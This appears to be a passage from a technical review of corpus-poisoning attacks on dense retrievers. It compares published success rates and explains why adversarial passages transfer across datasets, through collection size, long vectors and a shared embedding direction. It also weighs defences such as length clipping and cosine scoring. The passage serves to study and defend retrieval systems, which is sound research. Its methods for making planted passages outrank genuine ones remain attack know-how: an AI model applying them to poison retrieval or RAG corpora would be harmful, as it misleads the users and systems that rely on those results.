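Su and colleagues cut the collections to 10,000 passages to make comparisons across datasets fair. This removes the difference in size, at least among the larger collections, but it also changes what a place in the top 20 means.

Suppose 500 genuine Quora questions score higher than the adversarial passage for some query. In the full collection of 522,931, the passage ranks 501st and the attack fails. A random sample of 10,000 contains about 2% of the collection, so it includes about ten of those 500 questions. The passage now ranks around 11th, and the attack counts as a success.

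The top 20 of a random sample of $n$ passages from a collection of $N$ corresponds roughly to the top $20N/n$ of the full collection. The table applies this conversion to the seven collections in the 2024 experiment.

| Collection | Share kept | Top 20 of the sample is roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.1% | Top 17,700 of the full collection |
| NQ | 0.4% | Top 5,400 |
| Quora | 1.9% | Top 1,050 |
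| FiQA | 17% | Top 115 |
| SCIDOCS | 39% | Top 51 |
| SciFact | 100% | Top 20 |
| NFCorpus | 100% | Top 20 |

The criterion for success was much easier to meet on Quora than on SciFact, which probably explains some of the difference between them. It can't explain all the variation across datasets, because against ANCE, passages from MS MARCO succeeded on 69.8% of NFCorpus queries but only 18.0% of FiQA queries, even though the equivalent rank made success easier on FiQA. Su and colleagues point out that NFCorpus's small size, only 3,633 passages, helps an attacker.

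As in the source domains, the success rates from 2023 and 2024 aren't comparable. With Contriever as the retriever and adversarial passages from NQ, Zhong and colleagues (2023) report 76.1% on SCIDOCS, while Su and colleagues (2024) report 21.1%. The 2023 attack had the advantage of 50 passages instead of one, each of them longer, and 5,000 replacement steps instead of 2,000. But it used HotFlip, and its passages competed with all 25,657 genuine passages. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each one contributes to the 55-point gap.

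In the 2023 table, the attack was least successful on the two smallest collections, SCIDOCS and ArguAna, even though 50 passages make up a larger share of these than of the others. If the 50 inserted passages ranked no differently from genuine ones, at least one would reach the top 20 for about 11% of ArguAna's queries, compared with 0.04% of NQ's. The rates on SCIDOCS and ArguAna would probably be even lower if those collections were as large as NQ.

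### NQ and MS MARCO as sources

Su and colleagues conclude that passages optimised on MS MARCO generally transfer better than those optimised on NQ. Their AGGD results support this, with MS MARCO passages achieving the higher average attack success in 24 of the 25 combinations of retriever and target. In the exception, Contriever-ms on Quora, the MS MARCO passages have a standard deviation of 21.5 points. The advantage is clearest for ANCE, where it is well outside the standard deviations on all five targets. For Contriever on SCIDOCS, there is no real difference between MS MARCO (23.2%) and NQ (21.1%).

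The 2023 results do not show the same advantage. Of the seven unseen domains, MS MARCO did better on four and NQ on two, with a tie on HotpotQA, and the averages are almost identical at 89.0% and 89.3%. MS MARCO's largest lead is on TREC-COVID, where it amounts to five queries. NQ's largest lead is 11.5 points on FEVER, or about 770 queries, and NQ may be the closer source there because both datasets search Wikipedia. On most of the other targets, both rates are too close to 100% for either source to lead by much.

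The two experiments suggest that MS MARCO is the better source when the attacker has few passages, and that the choice of source matters much less with 50 passages against a retriever as weak as Contriever. The SCIDOCS results fit this explanation. With ten AGGD passages against Contriever, MS MARCO was ahead of NQ, 65.5% to 53.8%, but with 50 HotFlip passages NQ was ahead by 4.7 points. The explanation is only plausible because the experiments also used different search methods and collection sizes.

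Su and colleagues suggest that MS MARCO's advantage may come from its larger training set, which has 532,761 query-answer pairs compared with NQ's 132,803. The number of queries alone seems unlikely to matter much, because the attack targets the mean of the query vectors, and 132,803 queries are enough to estimate that mean very precisely. Ben-Tov and Sharif used only 25,000 MS MARCO queries, about 5% of the training set, and their GASLITE passages still transferred to other datasets.

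Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that the variety of MS MARCO's queries helps. The queries cover many subjects, so passages optimised on them may also match queries from a narrower field. Optimising on a random quarter of MS MARCO, which would have NQ's size but keep most of the variety, could separate the effect of variety from that of size. Neither team reports such a test.

### Why SCIDOCS and ArguAna are harder

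SCIDOCS and ArguAna had the lowest attack success rates in 2023 from both sources. SCIDOCS was also among the hardest targets in 2024, along with SciFact, but Su and colleagues did not include ArguAna. Several explanations are plausible, but none has been tested directly.

One possible explanation is that the queries in ArguAna and SCIDOCS look least like the source queries. Queries average 6 words in MS MARCO and 11 in FiQA, while ArguAna's are whole arguments and SCIDOCS's are paper titles. A passage optimised to match questions may have a low inner product with the vectors of such queries. Zhong and colleagues' test with one matched passage per query also suggests that SCIDOCS queries come from a very different distribution than NQ's. But an unfamiliar form of query does not always protect a domain, since the attack from NQ reached 97.9% success on FEVER, where the queries are claims.

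Another possibility is that genuine passages compete more strongly. ArguAna's collection consists of arguments, many presumably on the same topic as the query and written in the same way, so 20 of them may score very high. Papers that share technical vocabulary with a SCIDOCS title could also score very high. Checking this would require the score of the 20th-best genuine passage for each query in each domain, which neither Zhong and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report.

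Li and colleagues provide some evidence on ArguAna from an experiment testing whether the attack works without sample queries. They optimised passages to match the texts in the target collection instead. Against Contriever, adversarial passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection succeeded on more than 80% of queries on both ArguAna and FiQA. For ArguAna, 0.01% is a single passage, and it did better than the 50 passages from NQ, which reached 69.6%.

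Adversarial passages can therefore outrank the genuine arguments in ArguAna, and much of the shortfall in 2023 probably came from the mismatch between the source queries and ArguAna's. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Li and colleagues used their own version of the attack, and ArguAna suits their method unusually well, since its queries and passages are both arguments. SCIDOCS queries are only titles, so its passages might be a worse substitute for them.

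The attack on Contriever-ms was not consistently more successful in domains where the retriever is poor at finding the right passages. In 2026 Li and colleagues measured the retriever's ranking quality by nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that rewards relevant results near the top of the first ten. It scored 86.4 on Quora, 67.7 on SciFact, 33.0 on FiQA and 16.6 on SCIDOCS. With passages from NQ, AGGD's success rates in those four domains were 25.1%, 1.0%, 4.9% and 12.0%, so the attack was most successful on Quora, where ranking was best. The low score on SCIDOCS means that Contriever-ms often misses the papers that the query paper cites, but it may still find 20 others on the same subject that outscore the adversarial passage.

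Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised GASLITE passages on MS MARCO or NQ and measured their success in the top ten results on FiQA, SciFact and Quora. The passages transferred, with notably higher success rates on FiQA and SciFact, which each cover a single subject. Su and colleagues' single passages, by contrast, did worst on SciFact's scientific text against most retrievers.

Ben-Tov and Sharif hypothesize that the high rates come from the variety of the source queries. Collection size is at least as good an explanation. Compared with SciFact's collection, MS MARCO's is about 1,700 times as large and Quora's about 100 times as large, so a passage has far fewer competitors on SciFact. Su and colleagues' sampling removed most of that advantage. The number of passages may matter too, since success on SciFact rose sharply in their own experiment when they went from one passage to ten. Testing the same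 GASLITE passages on full-size and reduced collections would help to settle this.

### No cross-domain results for the newest models

The retrievers in the 2023 and 2024 experiments date from 2020 and 2021. A brief search found no similar measurements on embedding models from 2025 and 2026, but it may have missed some. When Li and colleagues attacked retrievers such as Qwen3 and GTE in 2026, they tested the passages on held-out queries from the same dataset. Ben-Tov and Sharif included three newer models (Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6 billion parameters, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella with 1.5 billion), but attacked them only on single queries and single topics. The demonstration in *TROPT* likewise covers one topic in one collection.

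A low success rate on held-out queries from the source domain doesn't show that the rate will be low in other domains. For DPR-nq, the rate was only 5.2% on MS MARCO, the source domain, but the same kind of passage succeeded on 26.0% of Quora queries. Most of the newer retrievers had much lower rates than Contriever in their source domains, and GTE's rate was zero, but they haven't been tested in other domains. Finding out whether they are more vulnerable there would require inserting the passages into other collections and running the queries.

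## Whether transfer comes from overlapping queries

The simplest explanation for cross-domain transfer is that queries in different domains overlap. NQ's 132,803 training questions cover many subjects, so some of them probably resemble questions in FiQA. If a FiQA question about mortgages is close to a cluster of NQ questions about money, the retriever could return the passage made for that cluster, just as it does for held-out NQ queries. The attack would then transfer to a new collection without having to match a new kind of query.

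### One matched passage per query

Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation with the 50 passages they had optimised on NQ against Contriever. For each test query they inserted only one of the 50, the one that should work best if overlap is the cause. They chose it by two rules:

- The nearest-query rule finds the NQ training query whose vector is most similar to the test query's, then takes the passage that scores highest for that training query.
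- The cluster rule assigns the test query to one of the 50 k-means clusters and takes the passage made for that cluster.

The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

| Test queries | All 50 passages | One passage, nearest-query rule | One passage, cluster rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (held-out) | 99.4 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| HotpotQA | 100.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| FEVER | 97.9 | 63.9 | 82.3 |
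| Quora | 97.2 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| MS MARCO | 95.3 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| FiQA | 94.1 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| TREC-COVID | 90.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| SCIDOCS | 76.1 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| ArguAna | 69.6 | 23.5 | 22.2 |

On SCIDOCS and ArguAna, a single matched passage loses about two thirds of the full rate. It loses about a fifth on FiQA and almost nothing on HotpotQA. Zhong and colleagues attribute the HotpotQA result to the similarity between its questions and NQ's. They conclude that the high transfer rates do not simply come from overlap between test and training queries.

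The two rules agree to within four points on every dataset except FEVER, where the cluster rule does 18 points better. FEVER's queries are claims, and the most similar question may be a poor guide to which passage suits a claim. The measured effect of overlap depends on the matching rule, and a better rule might have shown a larger effect.

### Fifty chances or one

If the matched passage reaches the top 20 on its own, adding the other 49 can't turn that success into a failure, because they can push it out only by entering the top 20 themselves. The difference between the columns is therefore exactly the share of queries for which the passage chosen by the cluster rule failed and at least one of the other 49 succeeded. That share is 47.5% on SCIDOCS and 20.1% on FiQA. Those successes came from passages made for other groups of queries, so matching by topic, at least as these rules do it,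 doesn't reproduce the full rate.

The test doesn't show that topic is unimportant, because it also reduces the attacker's passages from 50 to one, which would lower the success rate under any explanation. Even on held-out NQ queries, where the overlap is as large as possible, the rate falls by more than five points.

Separating the two effects would take a control that picks the single passage at random from the 50. If a random passage reached 3% of SCIDOCS queries, matching would have raised that share roughly ninefold, but matching would have contributed nothing if a random passage also reached 28%. Zhong and colleagues don't report this control, although it would have required no new passages.

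A simple calculation shows how low the random rate could be. If each passage reaches a share $p$ of the queries, and the passages succeed independently of each other, the share reached by at least one of the 50 is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

With $p = 0.028$, this comes to about 0.76, the full rate on SCIDOCS. Fifty passages that each succeed on only about 3% of queries could therefore together produce the published result. To produce FiQA's 94.1%, each passage would need to succeed on 5.5% of queries.

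Without assuming independence, we can conclude from the SCIDOCS result only that the average passage succeeds on between 1.5% and 76.1% of queries. The lower limit is 76.1% divided by 50, which applies if no two passages succeed on the same query, and the upper limit applies if all passages succeed on the same queries.

Very different accounts fit within that range:

- Suppose the matched passage reaches 28.6% of SCIDOCS queries and each of the others reaches 2.2%, all independently. Together they reach about 76%, and topic matters a great deal.
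- Suppose instead that for 24% of queries the genuine papers are too strong for any adversarial passage, and that for the rest every passage has a one-in-three chance whatever its topic. One passage then reaches about 25% of queries and 50 reach 76%, and topic doesn't matter at all.

The closest result to the missing control suggests that topic matters little. Su and colleagues optimised a single HotFlip passage on NQ as a whole. With Contriever as the retriever, it reached 27.0% of queries on SCIDOCS, 69.7% on FiQA and 79.0% on Quora. The matched passages did about as well (25–29%, 74% and 80–81%). But Su and colleagues used reduced collections and a shorter passage, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

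The comparison is cleaner on NQ itself because the collection and passage length are the same. A single passage made for all NQ queries reached 84.2% of held-out queries in the 2023 experiment, and an average of 80.1% when Li and colleagues reran the original code. A matched passage reached about 94%, so matching seems to add a modest 10 to 14 points within the source domain. However, a passage made for the wrong cluster might do worse than an all-purpose one.

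### Why the passages don't succeed independently

All 50 passages compete with the same genuine passages, so for any query they must exceed the same similarity threshold to be retrieved. That threshold is high if the collection has many good matches. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), which studies attacks that plant instructions in retrieved text, reports that failures often involved queries to which the genuine documents were more similar. On NFCorpus, where that similarity was low on average, the attack never failed.

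The passages also share features unrelated to topic. The same search produced them all against the same encoder, and if that search tends to produce long vectors, every passage gets a similar advantage on any query whose vector points in roughly the same direction as its own. Clustering makes the passages less alike, since it aims each one at different queries.

Measurements with different numbers of passages give some idea of the balance. In the 2023 experiment, ten passages missed 1.9% of held-out NQ queries on Contriever. Five independent sets of ten, each as good as the first, would have missed practically none, but 50 passages still missed 0.6%, or about 21 queries. The table makes the same comparison for some of the success rates Li and colleagues measured in 2026. Its third column shows the success rate expected if the 50 passages were five such independent sets.

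| Retriever and dataset | 10 passages | 50 passages, if independent | 50 passages, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms, NQ | 78.8 | >99.9 | 94.8 |
| DIVER, NQ | 10.6 | 42.9 | 20.7 |
| BGE-M3, NQ | 6.3 | 27.8 | 21.2 |
| BGE-M3, HotpotQA | 22.7 | 72.4 | 55.0 |
| BGE-M3, MS MARCO | 0.6 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 3.9 | 11.0 |

In the first four rows, the extra passages add less than they would if passages succeeded independently, presumably because they often succeed on queries the attack had already reached. In the last two rows, they add more. With 50 clusters, each passage has to match fewer, more similar queries, so adding passages can also make each one more effective.

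These rates all come from the source domain. In a distant domain such as SCIDOCS, the clusters may fit the queries so poorly that narrower clusters don't help. Checking this would require a separate success rate for each of the 50 passages.

### What passages made for one query can reach

If overlap were enough for transfer, a passage written for one query should also reach similar queries, and it sometimes does. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on automated fact-checking. One test used HealthVer, a set of health claims, many about COVID-19 or vaccines. The attackers inserted five passages for each of 100 claims. For 26% of the claims, a passage written for a different claim influenced the top five results.

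*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports a test of 100 adversarial documents, each aimed at one question, in a collection searched by Contriever. None reached the top five for any of 100 unrelated NQ questions. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%, but this is far below the 94% that Zhong and colleagues measured on financial questions. The comparison isn't exact, because they used 50 passages and counted the top 20. Still, it suggests that being adversarial isn't enough for a passage to be retrieved for unrelated queries, and that its wide reach comes from optimising it for many queries at once.

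Overlap also needn't involve shared words. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) built 256-character strings, mostly punctuation and word fragments, by changing one character at a time and keeping each change that raised the string's cosine similarity to a chosen query. The program rejected any string that contained a query word of three or more letters. Against Contriever, the strings outscored the best relevant passage for 90.6% of FiQA queries and 75.9% of ArguAna queries. Random strings almost never did in control tests.

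Gupta optimised each string for one query, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer. But it means that low vocabulary overlap between NQ and FiQA is weak evidence that passages won't transfer between them.

### Attacks that use no queries

An attack without sample queries removes any overlap with source queries. In their 2025 reproduction of HotFlip, Li and colleagues clustered the target collection's passages with k-means and optimised one adversarial passage per cluster. They kept the earlier objective but replaced the mean query vector with the mean vector of a batch of genuine passages. They ran the attack on ArguAna and FiQA, inserting adversarial passages equal in number to 0.01% to 0.5% of the collection, or roughly 1 to 43 passages for ArguAna and 6 to 288 for FiQA.

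The success rate was also over 80% on both datasets for Contriever-ms, as it was for Contriever with the smallest number of passages. Overlap between source and test queries cannot explain this result, because there were no source queries. The ArguAna result is especially hard to explain by topic, since one 50-token passage can hardly be about most of the subjects debated there.

But this attack wasn't cross-domain. Li and colleagues built the passages from the collection they then attacked, so the passages could still match its general subject and style. FiQA is a better test than ArguAna because its queries (questions of about 11 words) differ in form from its passages (posts of about 132 words), but both are about finance. Ruling out overlap of subject as well would require inserting the ArguAna passage into FiQA, or the FiQA passages into ArguAna, which Li and colleagues don't report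 doing.

The same attack had little effect on DPR-nq, DPR-mul or Dragon+, a retriever from 2023. This might mean that attacks on these models depend more on resembling the queries. A simpler possible explanation for DPR is that it encodes questions and passages with separate networks, so a vector close to the average passage may not be close to the questions. DPR-nq was also hard to attack with sample queries.

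Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, took a different approach. Their attack starts from a genuine document and looks for a nonsensical text with nearly the same vector. It has three steps:

1. The retriever converts the document into one vector per token.
2. A small network, trained afresh for each document, alters these vectors.
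3. A reconstruction model, trained beforehand to turn such vectors back into words, produces the adversarial text.

The small network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}}, 5)$$

where $L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the squared distance between the altered vectors and the originals, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is larger when the reconstructed words differ more from the original ones. The cap of 5 stops the network from pursuing different words at any cost to the distance.

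The researchers tested the attack on SimLM, a retriever trained on MS MARCO, with up to 100 queries per dataset. For each query, they took the document that SimLM ranked first, made an adversarial version of it without using the query, and inserted that version into the corpus. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the adversarial text reached the top 10 or top 50, with a HotFlip attack for comparison.

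| Dataset | Relation to SimLM's training data | Top 10 | Top 50 | HotFlip, top 10 | HotFlip, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 | In-domain | 43.4 | 79.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| TREC DL 20 | In-domain | 50.0 | 75.3 | 61.7 | 67.3 |
| NQ | Out-of-domain | 49.0 | 70.0 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| FiQA | Out-of-domain | 37.0 | 64.3 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | Out-of-domain | 42.2 | 63.3 | 44.9 | 54.4 |
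| Quora | Out-of-domain | 32.0 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |

The paper also reports an "attack success rate", but defines success differently, as the adversarial text outranking the lowest-ranked relevant document. On Quora, this rate is only 4.3%, though the text reached the top ten for 32% of queries.

The new attack did somewhat worse out of domain, though not by much on NQ. "Out-of-domain" here means outside the data on which SimLM was trained, and the experiments did not move finished passages from one domain to another. Each adversarial text imitates the top result for the query used to test it, so it is closely tied to that query even though the attacker never saw the query. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether overlapping queries explain transfer. They mainly show that SimLM remains vulnerable to attack on material unlike its training data.

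In a further experiment by the same team, each text did have to be retrieved for queries it wasn't built around. The team clustered whole collections, made an adversarial version of the document nearest each cluster's centre, and ran all the test queries. The success rate generally rose with the number of clusters. It was highest on Touché-2020, where inserting about 38 texts, or 0.01% of the collection's size, was enough for a high rate. They suggest that Touché-2020 is more exposed because it has more relevant documents per query, 19 on average compared with 1.2 for NQ and 2.6 for FiQA. A typical document, or one like it, would then be a good answer to more queries, and a text imitating that document would match more of them. This is a form of overlap between the texts and the target domain itself.

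## Why vector length and crowded embeddings help a passage transfer

A passage can score higher, whatever the query is about, if its vector is long or points close to a direction that all query vectors share. Vector length matters when the retriever scores by inner product. A passage optimised on Wikipedia questions keeps both properties in a collection of financial posts, because the retriever gives a text the same vector wherever it is stored.

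### Length multiplies the score

With $\theta$ as the angle between the two vectors, the inner product of a query and a passage is

$$E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p) = \|E_Q(q)\| \, \|E_P(p)\| \cos\theta$$

The query vector's length is the same for every passage in the collection, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the passage vector's length does. Doubling it doubles the passage's score for every query less than 90 degrees away and makes the score more negative for queries more than 90 degrees away.

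Suppose the query vector has length 1. A genuine passage's vector is fairly well aligned with it, while an adversarial passage's vector is less aligned but longer. The last column gives the score if the operator shortens any passage vector longer than 1.75 to that length.

| Passage | Length | Cosine | Score | Score with a limit of 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
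| Adversarial | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The adversarial passage ranks first only because its vector is long. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers should rely mainly on vector length, because no vector can point closely towards a wide range of queries. Their attack favors long vectors without explicitly targeting length, because its objective is an inner product, which increases with length. The passages it produced against Contriever had much longer vectors than ordinary Wikipedia passages.

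How much longer the vectors of adversarial passages are than those of genuine ones depends on the retriever. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues measured vector lengths for their attack on ArguAna that used no sample queries. Against Contriever, adversarial passages averaged 8.51 and genuine passages 1.69. Against Dragon+, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%.

These averages show how closely an adversarial passage must align with the query. A genuine passage scores highest when its cosine with the query is 1, and an adversarial passage beats that score if its own cosine is greater than the genuine length divided by the adversarial length. For Contriever, this ratio is 1.69/8.51, or about 0.2, so an adversarial passage of average length with a cosine above 0.2 outscores every genuine passage of average length, however relevant. For Dragon+, it would need a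 cosine above 0.93.

A cosine of 0.2 may not be hard to reach. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested short toxic statements against 50 unrelated MS MARCO queries, one statement and one query at a time. With Contriever, the statements had an average inner product of 0.46 with the queries. Adding the query itself to the statement raised the average to 1.41, which was enough to reach the top ten for 96% of the queries. A vector with the same direction as the unrelated statement's but five times its length would score about 2.3. No real text may have that exact vector, but the calculation shows how a passage could outrank one that contains the query without being about anything in the query.

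### The clipping experiment

Zhong and colleagues tested how much length matters by capping the length of passage vectors at $\alpha$, using Contriever on NQ. The table gives the attack success rate and the retriever's accuracy without an attack, which is the percentage of queries with a correct passage in the top 20.

| Limit on length | Attack success rate | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 56.7 |
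| 2.25 | 7.2 | 52.4 |
| 2.00 | 3.2 | 52.6 |
| 1.75 | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| 1.50 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Close to 0 (cosine similarity) | 0.0 | 49.8 |

Limiting vector length to 1.75 cut the passages' success rate from 99.4% to 0.6% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The limit did not change the direction of the passages' vectors, so nearly all of their success on NQ depended on length.

The formula printed for this operation has its fraction upside down:

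$$E_{\text{clip}}(p) = E_P(p)\,\frac{\|E_P(p)\|}{\min(\|E_P(p)\|,\alpha)}$$

With a limit of 1.75, this would stretch the adversarial vector in the example from 2.5 to about 3.57 and raise its score to 1.43. The formula that does what the text describes is

$$E_{\text{clip}}(p) = E_P(p)\,\frac{\min(\|E_P(p)\|,\alpha)}{\|E_P(p)\|}$$

This is almost certainly a misprint, not an error in the experiment. As the limit approaches zero, the corrected formula gives all vectors the same length, so it ranks passages by cosine similarity, as Zhong and colleagues say it should. The printed formula would give long vectors even more weight.

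Vector length also carries some useful information. Clipping at 2.25 lowers accuracy by 4.3 points. Since clipping changes only vectors above the limit, some genuine passages must have vectors longer than 2.25, and that length was helping the retriever. Discarding length lowers accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy varies by only about a point, in no clear order, across limits from 1.50 to 2.25, so it gives no reason to prefer 1.75.

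Both the source and the test queries came from NQ, so the experiment didn't measure cross-domain transfer. Zhong and colleagues also optimised the passages for the unclipped retriever. An attacker who knew about the clipping would focus more on the vector's direction, so the 0.0% in the last row doesn't mean that retrievers using cosine similarity are immune.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tried such an adaptation against Contriever-ms. They added a penalty for long vectors to GASLITE, then discarded every passage whose vector was longer than any genuine passage's. The length limit removed most of the attack's success on this retriever, but ten passages aimed at queries on a single topic still reached the top ten for 9.6% of held-out queries. Without these restrictions, a single passage can reach the top ten for essentially all of them.

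Their ideal vectors match the mean of each query cluster exactly and, for inner-product retrievers, have a length at the 99th percentile of genuine passages. Against Contriever-ms, the actual GASLITE passages did better than these vectors. The passages could hardly have had better directions on average, so their extra length is the likely reason.

### Not every inner-product retriever allows long vectors

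Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine retrievers, four that score by inner product and five by cosine similarity. The inner-product retrievers were generally more vulnerable, and the attack succeeded most where it produced the longest vectors. Under inner-product scoring, a passage with a long enough vector would in theory be retrieved for any query with which it has a positive cosine, though Ben-Tov and Sharif claim this for all queries.

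The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring function, because the nine models also differ in training and architecture. The two most closely matched models are both built on MPNet, a language model similar to BERT. One uses cosine similarity and the other the inner product, but they also combine their token vectors differently. Attacking the two models that Thakur and colleagues trained would be a cleaner test, because those differ only in the scoring function.

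An attacker can do little to increase vector length in ANCE, one of the four inner-product retrievers, because its last step, layer normalisation, rescales every vector to a similar size. In the tests with one query at a time, the unrelated toxic statements had an average inner product of 698 with the query, and fully optimised passages reached 719, a gain of 3% from better direction and greater length combined. On Contriever, the same optimisation raised the average from 0.46 to 3.45.

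Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why some inner-product models allow much longer vectors than others. A plausible reason is pooling, which combines a passage's token vectors into one vector. Contriever and Contriever-ms average the token vectors. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a length of about 0.71, but two copies of (1, 0) average to a vector of length 1. An attacker could therefore lengthen the passage vector by choosing tokens whose vectors all point the same way, unlike those in ordinary prose.

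The other two inner-product models, ANCE and the second MPNet model, represent a passage by the vector of one special token at its start. In models of this type, the last layer normalises each token vector, so the length of a single vector can increase less. Comparing the token vectors of adversarial and genuine passages would show whether this happens in Contriever.

### A direction that all queries share

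A longer vector can't help a passage against a retriever that uses cosine similarity. Some of these retrievers are still much easier to attack than others, possibly because of how their vectors are arranged.

We can split each query vector into the mean of all query vectors, $m$, and a remainder $r_q$ that belongs to that query:

$$E_Q(q) = m + r_q$$

The score of a passage $p$ then has two parts as well:

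$$E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p) = m^\top E_P(p) + r_q^\top E_P(p)$$

The first part is the same for every query. If queries from different domains all have a large component along $m$, a passage aligned with $m$ gets a good score from each of them, whatever the passage is about.

Suppose the first coordinate represents the shared direction, the second finance and the third science. A finance query is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a science query at (0.8, 0, 0.6). An adversarial passage at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.8 with both, although it is about neither subject.

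The attack tends to push a passage towards the shared direction because it optimises the passage towards the mean of many source queries, where their individual parts largely cancel out. The mean of the two queries above is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), which is closer to the shared direction than either query is, and averaging over more subjects would bring it closer still. With 50 clusters, less cancels out because each cluster's mean keeps some of its own topic.

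But genuine passages have a shared part too, so a high score isn't enough. If $m$ contributes the same amount to every passage's score, it can't change the ranking. The adversarial passage gains only if it aligns more closely with the shared direction than genuine passages do, and that gain has to outweigh their better match to the query's own part.

The size of the advantage is easy to work out in a simplified case. Let all vectors have length 1, and let every query and genuine passage have the same cosine $s$ with the shared direction. The adversarial passage points exactly in that direction, so it scores $s$ for every query. A genuine passage scores

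$$s^2 + (1-s^2)\,t$$

where $t$ is the cosine between its own part and the query's own part. It beats the adversarial passage only if

$$t > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

With $s = 0.8$, as in the example, a genuine passage needs a $t$ above 0.44 to outrank the adversarial passage. A moderately relevant one with $t = 0.3$ scores 0.75 and ranks below it, while a better match with $t = 0.6$ scores 0.86 and ranks above it. The adversarial passage therefore reaches the top 20 unless the collection contains at least 20 genuine passages with $t$ above 0.44. A specialised collection may have that many for most of its queries, in which case the attack fails despite the adversarial passage's high score.

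### Measuring how crowded the vectors are

Anisotropy is the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine between random pairs of texts. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, away from zero. A much higher average means the vectors have a direction in common. In the simplified case above, the average cosine between unrelated texts is $s^2$.

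Ben-Tov and Sharif tested toxic statements that were unrelated to the queries, so these statements give an idea of the range. The table shows the average cosine between statement and query for each of the five cosine retrievers. The last two columns give $s$ and the required match $t$, calculated from that average for the simplified case.

| Retriever | Average cosine with an unrelated query | Implied $s$ | Match a genuine passage needs |
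|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| MPNet (cosine version) | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The last two columns are rough, because toxic statements aren't typical passages and real texts don't all have the same shared part, but the difference between E5 and MiniLM is very large. On E5, an unrelated statement has a cosine of nearly 0.7 with a query, and a genuine passage needs a fairly specific match to beat a vector in the shared direction, whereas on MiniLM almost any relevant passage would beat one.

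Attack success differs in the same way. Ben-Tov and Sharif found E5 consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, and retrievers with more crowded embeddings (higher anisotropy) tended to be easier to attack with a single passage aimed at one topic. They suggest that an attacker needs more passages to cover queries that spread over a wider range of directions. They also relate the attack to hubness, a known phenomenon in which a few vectors, called hubs, are close to unusually many others, and an adversarial passage is in effect an artificial hub.

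MiniLM's robustness doesn't seem to come from its vectors being hard to steer. When GASLITE targeted one query at a time, it reached an average cosine of 0.974 on MiniLM and 0.971 on E5. The retrievers differed only when one passage had to match many queries. The ideal vectors described earlier, which involve no text, also did far better on E5 than on MiniLM.

This is still a correlation among very few models. MiniLM has half as many layers and dimensions as E5 and was trained differently, so any of these differences could contribute to the gap. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the effect of anisotropy as a hypothesis and leave the question of cause to later work.

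They name a third factor, the variety of the attacked queries. More varied queries are harder to attack and require more passages, but those passages transfer better to other query sets. The shared-direction argument would account for both findings. Varied queries have less in common, so their mean vector is shorter and a passage matches each of them less well. But averaging also cancels out their topics more completely, so a larger share of the mean vector is common to queries in general.

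Ben-Tov and Sharif also suspect that retrievers are more vulnerable on queries unlike those in their training data, which would make new domains easier to attack. Their example is Contriever, the only one of the nine retrievers not trained on MS MARCO. Even passages filled with sample queries worked against it on single topics. But Contriever also allows very long vectors, so it is a poor test of this idea.

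### The evidence from 2026

In 2026, Li and colleagues measured anisotropy in seven newer retrievers. For each one, they averaged the cosine similarity of 100,000 pairs of passages sampled from a collection. They left out Contriever because its long adversarial vectors would have distorted the comparison.

On MS MARCO, the average cosine had a correlation of 0.91 with the success rate of corpus poisoning. The correlation is statistically significant, but with only seven retrievers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.99. It may also mostly reflect a difference between two groups of retrievers, since with 50 passages, three had success rates between 6% and 10% and the other four were below 1%.

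Li and colleagues don't report a comparable link between average cosine and poisoning on NQ or HotpotQA. They calculated 36 correlations across two measures of geometry, six kinds of disturbance and three datasets, so some are likely to look significant by chance. Average cosine more consistently predicted how much misspelled queries and synonyms reduced a retriever's performance.

The second measure, IsoScore, describes how evenly the embeddings use the available dimensions. Its correlations with poisoning were 0.65 on NQ, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO, none of them significant. The positive sign is also unexpected, since it would mean that retrievers using their dimensions more evenly were easier to poison. The evidence linking crowding to poisoning therefore applies only to crowding measured by the angles between vectors.

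To test whether crowding causes instability, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 embedding model with a penalty on high cosine similarity between documents. On FiQA, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139 while ranking quality stayed at 35.5. The penalty did not consistently make the model more stable against misspelled, reordered or reworded queries. They conclude that average cosine is more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target.

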